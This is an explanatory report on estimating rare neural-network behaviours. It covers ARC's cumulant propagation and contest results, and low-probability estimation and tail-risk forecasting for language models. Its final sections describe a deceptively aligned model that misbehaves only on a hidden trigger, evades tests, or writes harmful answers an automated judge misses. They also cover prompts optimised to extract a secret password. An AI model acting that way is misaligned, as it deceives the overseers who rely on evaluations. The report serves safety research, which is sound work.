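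These comparisons count FLOPs, and the method does less well when measured by running time. In tests on modern graphics processors, it still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than in the FLOP comparisons. Most of the running time went on a small share of the operations, which the researchers had programmed inefficiently. The FLOP counts also leave out repeated work that better code could avoid. For instance, they include only about 5 of every 32 operations that the current code performs when multiplying fourth-order cumulants by the weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap, but nobody has yet shown this.

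### Rare events and training

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested rare events by replacing the final ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that the input is above 3. They used 205 random networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, and compared the factorised version at K = 3 with sampling that used about the same amount of compute, which was enough for 5,695 runs.

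With that many runs, sampling becomes less accurate than always estimating 0 once the probability falls below 1/5,695, or about 2 in 10,000. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% even for probabilities 100 times lower, at about 2 in a million. At that level, sampling has a relative error of about 1,000% and would need over 6 million runs, more than 1,000 times as many, to reach 30%.

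Two of the baselines combined sampling with reasoning about the final layer. One estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assumed the input was Gaussian. The other also estimated the third cumulant from samples, and did better. Cumulant propagation beat both, so its advantage came partly from calculating the third cumulants more accurately than 5,695 samples could measure them.

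The advantage ended at probabilities of about 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating 0. The deceptive assistant in the earlier example slips up on only one in 10¹² test inputs, which is about 20,000 times rarer. The event in this experiment is also much simpler than a deliberate catastrophe. A neuron in a random network exceeds 3 when many small influences add up by chance, and a few cumulants describe that process well. A model that acts on a specific cue has structure that a random network is unlikely to contain.

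Cumulant propagation can also be used to train a network, because its estimate varies smoothly with the weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with 4 hidden layers. They treated the two as one large network with a shared input, then used cumulant propagation with K = 2 to estimate the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. At each of 256 steps, they changed the student's weights to lower this estimate.

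The student learned well without either network processing any examples. But ordinary training was slightly more efficient when it used batches of 36 random examples, which matched the compute used per step. One possible reason is that the guarantees apply only to random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as it starts to learn. Another is that sampling errors are unrelated from step to step and tend to cancel out, while cumulant propagation has a consistent bias, which can push the weights in the same wrong direction each time.

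### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC has also tried to match sampling on other random problems. Each problem has m random conditions, and the task is to find the average, over a random point x, of a product of m factors, one for each condition.

In one of these problems, each condition is that x lies in a particular half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat cut through the origin. Each factor is 1 if x is in its half-space and 0 otherwise, so the average of the product is the probability that x lies in all m half-spaces. This is also the probability that every neuron in a single random ReLU layer is active.

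ARC's method builds up the product one factor at a time, using a low-degree polynomial to approximate the product so far. It multiplies this polynomial by the next factor exactly, then approximates the result with another low-degree polynomial, which keeps the expression from becoming unmanageably complex. ARC calls methods like this deduction–projection estimators because they alternate between exact deduction and simplification. Cumulant propagation works the same way, but goes layer by layer instead of factor by factor.

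An example with two half-spaces shows how well a simple polynomial can work. Suppose x follows a standard Gaussian and we want the probability that it lies in both half-spaces. The half-spaces face in directions a and b, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between a and b. The best linear approximation to the first half-space's indicator function is 1/2 + 0.399(a·x). Multiplying this by the second indicator function and averaging over x gives 1/4 + 0.159ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592, while the exact answer, 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), is 0.26594. Treating the two half-spaces as independent would give 0.25.

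With more half-spaces, the estimator has to choose which information to keep. It needs the product so far, h, only in order to calculate the average of h(x)g(x), where g is the product of the remaining factors. ARC knows the distribution of those factors, so it can calculate which features of h are likely to matter. These are the leading eigenfunctions of

k(x, y) = E[g(x)g(y)],

where the average is over the random choice of g. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue that measures how much it typically affects the final answer. If the estimator drops a part d of h, the expected squared error is at most λ times the average of d², where λ is the largest eigenvalue among the features dropped.

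The same approach applies to random 3-SAT, where each factor is 1 if the assignment x satisfies a random clause and 0 otherwise. The average is the formula's satisfaction probability, p. The earlier hardness results don't rule out success here, because this test averages the error over random formulas.

It also applies to permanents. The permanent of a square matrix is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum covers every such choice. If the entries are independent and average 0, these products are uncorrelated, so matching sampling is trivial. ARC therefore worked on a harder kind of random matrix.

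In working notes released as an interim update, ARC reports that it can roughly match or outperform sampling on half-spaces and 3-SAT, ignoring logarithmic factors, but is further behind on permanents. The method relies on the problems being highly symmetric, which makes the eigenfunctions easier to find. A second method for 3-SAT writes each factor as a sum of a few simple terms. It needs less randomness, since it works even if an adversary chooses the size of each term, as long as the signs are random.

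### A public contest on deeper networks

Depth remained the estimators' main weakness on random networks, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to the public. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC runs with the competition platform AIcrowd, contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron. Only the estimates for the final layer count towards the score. Contestants can use any method, including sampling, although ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

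AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the size of the networks and the budget for each round:

| Round | Width | Layers | FLOPs per network | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1/64 |

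In every round, the budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network. An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget it used, and lower scores are better. The fraction has a lower limit so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little of the budget. Above that limit, plain sampling gets about the same score whatever its sample size, because halving the number of samples doubles the mean squared error and halves the fraction of the budget used.

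Phase 1 favoured sampling. AIcrowd reported that the best-performing methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The details come from contestants. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the published write-ups with help from a language model. The scores below are for the public test networks:

| Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Best published entry from Team Puffi, sampling with a mechanistic correction | 0.9 |
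| skye_nygaard, a fixed set of inputs | 1.55 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Methods that track only means and covariances | about 9 |
| Mechanistic entry from Team Puffi | 16.5 |

Several of the strongest published entries ran the network on a carefully chosen set of inputs. Doubling the input of a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, so contestants could account for the length of the input exactly and only had to average over its direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of directions spread very evenly around a sphere and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Other teams reduced the computation further by skipping neurons that were almost never active. These methods use the network's structure, but they still assume that the network behaves much the same on untested directions as on tested ones. A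 mechanistic estimate, in ARC's sense, can't rely on that assumption.

Mechanistic reasoning was more useful as a supplement to sampling. Team Puffi calculated cumulants for the first nine layers, compared them with the averages in its sample, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. According to jamesrahenry, this reduced the squared error by 17.6% on average and improved the estimate for 34 of 50 networks.

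Team Puffi's separate mechanistic entry scored about 2.5 times worse than plain sampling, but it improved on ARC's method. It kept a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants, which cut the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's method at K = 3. It also had about half the error of K = 4 while using roughly 1/200 of the compute. In Team Puffi's tests, the error grew as depth to the power 2.21 for the new method, 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4. The last two are fairly close to the powers of 3 and 4 that ARC had conjectured.

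To test how much this approach could improve, another contestant replaced the estimated means and covariances at every layer with the true ones. The score improved to about 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, better than the best published entry. Nobody has a way to calculate the true values with a practical amount of compute, but the test suggests that most of the error comes from tracking the means and covariances through many layers.

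The published write-ups are a selective sample. The first version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who found 864 submissions with better scores than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. The top two entries had scores that no published method could explain, and had disappeared from the public ranking by the time Phase 1 closed. The public scores are also provisional, because AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries privately when it launched Phase 2.

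The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for the best algorithmic ideas as well as for the best scores. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic methods and express less interest in entries that rely heavily on sampling. A method could therefore win one of the algorithmic prizes for improving on cumulant propagation even if it performed worse than sampling.

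For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. If the conjecture about depth is right, the error of K = 2 would be about 64 times smaller than in Phase 1, while the error from 65,000 samples would stay about the same. K = 2 would use only about 5% of the new compute budget, by ARC's published operation counts. The factorised version with K = 3 would need about four times the budget, so contestants who wanted third-order cumulants had to find a way to track them with less computation.

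*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early entry that gave 75% of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and 25% to sampling. The entry's reported score on 100 public networks was about 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 25% better than its baseline, and it used 9% of the budget. Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant's post on AIcrowd's forum gives 15 November as the announcement date for the winners. The Phase 1 results can't show whether the wider networks were enough to put a mechanistic method ahead.

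## How do estimators perform on trained networks and language models?

Cumulant propagation relies on the sums inside wide random networks being nearly Gaussian, but training can make them far from Gaussian. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied the simple case of a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights.

### A network with one trained layer

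The network takes n₀ inputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and passes them through n₁ hidden neurons, where n₁ is much larger than n₀. The weights into the hidden neurons are random and fixed. A single output neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations, with trained weights v, and applies an activation function. The task is to estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same compute.

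ARC divides the task into two problems. In the first, v can be anything, including the worst case, and the estimator receives a helpful explanation π. In the second, train-and-explain, gradient descent trains v to fit some target function, and an algorithm has to produce π from the full record of training in about as long as the training took. The case here is a small instance of the second problem.

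Low-order cumulants are not enough to estimate the average output here. Let f(x) be the sum that reaches the output neuron. With random v, f(x) is nearly Gaussian, so its mean and variance describe it well. But training could make f(x) close to (z² − 1)/√2, where z is one of the inputs. This function has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but its third, fourth and fifth cumulants are about 2.8, 12 and 68 rather than 0. If the output neuron is a ReLU, an estimator that used only the mean and variance would return 0.399, but the true average is 0.342. Making the hidden layer wider would not reduce this error, and sampling would be more accurate after a few hundred runs.

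ARC instead describes f itself. A polynomial in the inputs can approximate f well, and ARC stores its coefficients in tensors, one for each degree. A tensor of degree d is a table with d indices, each running over the n₀ inputs, so degree 1 gives a list and degree 2 a square matrix. These tensors determine all the cumulants of f(x), which give the average output.

If f has only a degree-2 part with matrix A, a standard formula gives its r-th cumulant, for r of 2 or more, as

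2ʳ⁻¹ × (r − 1)! × tr(Aʳ).

Here tr(Aʳ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Aʳ, the matrix product of r copies of A. In the example above, A has a single non-zero entry, 1/√2, so the third cumulant is 8/(√2)³, or about 2.8.

Tensors of higher degree can join up in many other shapes. Four copies of a degree-3 tensor have 12 indices, which can be paired in 10,395 ways, although many of these give the same result and some drop out. To get the cumulants, ARC has to add up the results for every possible arrangement, and there are infinitely many.

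The explanation π supplies the tensors. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the degree-3 tensor has a million entries, about as many as v has. ARC calculates that π has room for all the required tensors as long as the budget is below n₁ runs. ARC also believes that an algorithm could learn the tensors in parallel with gradient descent.

The unsolved step in 2025 was adding up the arrangements. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, each run of the network takes so long that a brute-force sum can be done in the same time. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for faster ways to calculate each term and identify the negligible ones. This problem was probably still open in 2026, since ARC's overview from that year doesn't claim a full understanding of any non-trivial example.

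A complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complicated. It would also cover only a small part of what training does, because the first layer stays random and so the network can't learn its own features.

### Networks small enough to take apart

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also studied tiny networks whose weights were all learned in training. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and update their hidden neurons after each one. ARC aims to estimate each network's accuracy on random lists mechanistically.

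| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | does not match sampling |

The smallest network gives each of its two positions a score. The difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost the same. The size of the area where it errs gives an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations,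 whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. The calculation involves about 40 bits of surprise. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, so it considers the network fully understood.

Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the network's input. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the number of checks.

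The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out what five of them do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest when one particular number is left out. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have too many strong connections to analyse this way, and the errors from ARC's approximations grow as the neurons become more complex.

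Sampling is hard to beat even here, since 10,000 random lists measure the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center says matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough" and has set it as a public challenge. A method's error has to be low on average over many copies of the network with slightly altered weights, to rule out lucky guesses.

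ARC's researchers worked out these explanations largely by hand from the finished weights. The results show how hard it can be to explain even a very small network after training, but they don't show whether it would be easier with an algorithm that tracked the network during training.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested estimators on three trained language models without trying to explain the models fully. The models are transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each model reads a string of tokens (words or word fragments), scores each of 48,262 possible next tokens, and outputs the highest-scoring one. The task is to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token when the input is random.

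The inputs came from eight formally specified distributions, each of which draws every token independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and a third English words in random order. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four distributions and kept the other four for the final tests, which gave similar results.

To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The rarest appeared only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so their measured probabilities are uncertain by about 50%. The estimators could use only about 65,000 runs, so few that plain sampling would nearly always return 0.

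#### Searching for the output

Two of the methods use importance sampling, and they differ in how they look for inputs that produce the target token.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling looks at one position in the input at a time. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target's score, on average. It then draws the tokens that help more often. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, and sᵢ(x) is its estimated effect, the new probability is proportional to

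pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. The method repeats this over 256 batches and improves its estimates of the effects after each one.

This method still draws each token independently, so it can miss combinations of tokens that matter, such as when the target's score is high only if the last two tokens of the input are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling handles such cases by using the target's score on the whole input. It starts from a random input and repeatedly proposes changing one token, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that makes it visit high-scoring inputs more often.

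#### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The other two methods fit a probability distribution to the model's activations or scores on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often the rare output would occur under that distribution. Wu and Hilton call this approach activation extrapolation, and it doesn't involve searching for an input that produces the rare output.

Gaussian Logit Difference is a simple baseline that measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score. Suppose that this gap averages 12 points and has a standard deviation of 2.4. The target comes first only if the gap closes completely, which is five standard deviations from the average. Under a bell curve, this has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. (The version in the experiments uses a similar formula with a few adjustable constants.)

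Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the presumption of independence. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 inputs and record the list of activations from which it calculates its final scores.
2. Choose a direction in the space of activations, namely the direction of the smallest change from the average activations that would put the target first. (The method first rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction.)
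3. Split each recorded list into the part that lies along this direction and the part that remains.
4. Treat the two parts as independent, combine every first part with every second part, and report the fraction of combinations that would put the target first.

This turns 65,000 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the two parts are independent, and the target comes first only when both are unusual in ways that each occur once in 10,000 inputs. The sample would contain about six or seven examples of each unusual part, but almost certainly no input with both. Combining the parts would still give an estimate of about one in 100 million. A sorting trick avoids checking the combinations one by one.

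#### How the methods ranked

The scores below use the ratio described earlier, averaged over the eight distributions, and lower is better. The first column is for the best possible constant guess, which stands in for sampling.

| Layers | Constant | Gaussian baseline | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Token-gradient importance sampling | Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
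| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and the Gaussian baseline was barely better than a constant guess. Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat both importance-sampling methods in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Its lead over the constant guess shrank from 0.80 in the one-layer model to 0.46 in the four-layer model, while the lead of the Metropolis–Hastings method grew. Wu and Hilton think combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

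None of the methods was very accurate. The best score on the 4-layer model was 1.48, which an estimate would get if it were 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. To avoid infinite penalties for estimates of 0, Wu and Hilton also helped the methods by adjusting each one's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. A developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened would have no such probabilities to fit a formula to.

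With many more runs, Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved at first but then levelled off, and it still performed worse than importance sampling. The remaining error therefore comes from its assumption that the two parts are independent.

#### Why extrapolation still matters

Importance sampling returns 0 when its search finds no input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256. Finding such an input is infeasible there, but treating the output as random still gives a probability estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

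Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, but a model can be trained to lower an extrapolated estimate without bad inputs. Extrapolation can also take less compute when there are many outputs to check, since Quadratic Logit Decomposition used the same 65,000 runs for every target token, while importance sampling needed a new set for each.

But neither extrapolation method is mechanistic in ARC's sense, because both generalise from activations on sampled inputs. The experiments also covered only single tokens, which a developer could block. The behaviour that worries safety researchers usually takes many steps, such as forming a plan and carrying it out.

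### Rare answers from larger models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for the same input, so only the input was random. A chatbot's output is usually partly random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell and colleagues therefore fixed the request and estimated how often the answer would be harmful.

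They first sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

To estimate the rates with fewer answers, the researchers used activation steering to make an unsafe version of each model. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model wrote. The unsafe version gives harmful answers more often, so the method weights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version.

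Long answers make these weights unstable. If the unsafe version is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 tokens, it is about 17,000 times more likely to write the whole answer. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing the two models' probabilities and by switching to the original model after the first few tokens.

Estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across the benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, though the tests used only 20 prompts for each.

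The comparison leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. It therefore doesn't show whether the method is accurate for probabilities far below one in 10,000, although the method also produced much smaller estimates. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for a model called Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% when another AI system reworded the request. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a very similar one.

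### Forecasting from the worst results so far

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate the risk posed by prompts that nobody has tried. Hydrologists, for instance, use this branch of statistics to predict the highest flood in 1,000 years from a century of records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to a small set of prompts to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

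The method first measures each test prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour being studied. It converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. It then extends the line to rarer prompts.

On such a line, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and halving it again at each further step gives a forecast of 10⁻² for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the most dangerous in 100,000. A test that drew one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have found nothing.

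Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. To avoid generating huge numbers of answers, they mostly calculated the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the results from all the test prompts.

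The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been large. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the distribution's tail, the part that contains the rare, dangerous prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that when the second assumption fails, the forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error. But they can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare and especially dangerous kind of input.

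The researchers built two such cases on purpose. In one, a simulated agent had to cross a grid, and about 1.5 in every 1,000 grids were full of traps. A test set of about 100 grids had an 86% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of about 2,000 had a 95% chance of containing at least one. In the other, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and a few prompts contained text optimised to extract it. In one illustration, the forecast chance of a leak on the worst prompt was 35%, but the true chance was 93%.

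Their remedy is to change the model so that the forecasts become accurate. At each step, they made a new split of a pool of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, measured the forecast error, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce it. The error is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and true probabilities. On passwords that had not appeared in training, this method cut the squared error for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training against leaks cut it by less than a factor of 20. The main experiment used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a smaller test on a model with 8 billion gave a similar ranking but a smaller improvement.

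A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In the illustration, the forecast after training was 97.8% and the true figure was 98.3%, so the forecast was accurate, but the model leaked more often than before. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this in their main experiments by blocking any change that would raise a prompt's risk. Their approach also needs examples of the rare danger in the training pool, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of failure that the pool leaves out.

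### If the system avoids failing when observed

The studies differ in the access they need and in how rare an event they could check. Some entries in the last column count inputs and others count answers to one prompt, so they aren't all on the same scale.

| Method | Needs the weights? | Needs an observed failure? | Largest model tested | Rarest event checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Yes | Yes | 4-layer transformer | 1 in a billion inputs |
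| Wu and Hilton, activation extrapolation | Yes, for the better method | No | 4-layer transformer | 1 in a billion inputs |
| Angell and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from the unsafe version | Phi-4 | about 1 in 10,000 answers |
| Jones and colleagues | No, only output probabilities | No, if those probabilities are available | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | the worst of 90,000 prompts |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Yes, to retrain the model | Not in the test set, but the training pool must include the rare danger | 8 billion parameters | the worst of about 2,000 prompts |

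Suppose a deceptively aligned model gives harmful answers only when it sees a cue that testers can't produce. On every other prompt, it is no more likely to do so than a safe model. All of these methods could then miss the danger, for different reasons.

Importance sampling over inputs can use gradients to search for the cue when part of the cue already raises the target's score, but not when the model reacts only to the complete cue, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Activation extrapolation doesn't need the cue, but it fits a distribution to activations from inputs that lack it. If the part of the model that responds to the cue is inactive on all those inputs, the distribution will contain no information about that part.

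The method from Angell and colleagues could accurately estimate the rate of harmful answers to a test prompt and still miss the danger on prompts with the cue. The unsafe version might answer the test prompt harmfully, but the method's weights would correctly scale the estimate down to the original model's tiny rate on that prompt. The rate on prompts with the cue would remain unknown. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable misaligned system could write harmful answers that the automated judge doesn't recognise.

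Forecasts from the highest scores fail because the test set leaves out prompts with the cue, which are rare and dangerous. If one prompt in a million contains the cue, there is a 99.9% chance that none of 1,000 test prompts contains it, but a 63% chance that at least one of a million prompts in use does. Training the model so that its failures are predictable doesn't help if the training pool also lacks the cue.

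A forecast might still detect a less careful system, one whose chance of misbehaving rises gradually as prompts look less like tests. The most realistic test prompts would then have slightly higher elicitation probabilities, and the forecast could pick up that trend before any harmful answer appeared.

None of these studies tests whether an estimate is as well informed as the AI system or the training process that produced it. They compare estimates with frequencies measured on inputs that the researchers could produce, and none of the estimators uses a record of how training shaped the model. A direct test would need pairs of models that behave alike on every available input, with one model in each pair trained to have a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. An estimator would pass if it could tell the two models apart without being given the trigger.
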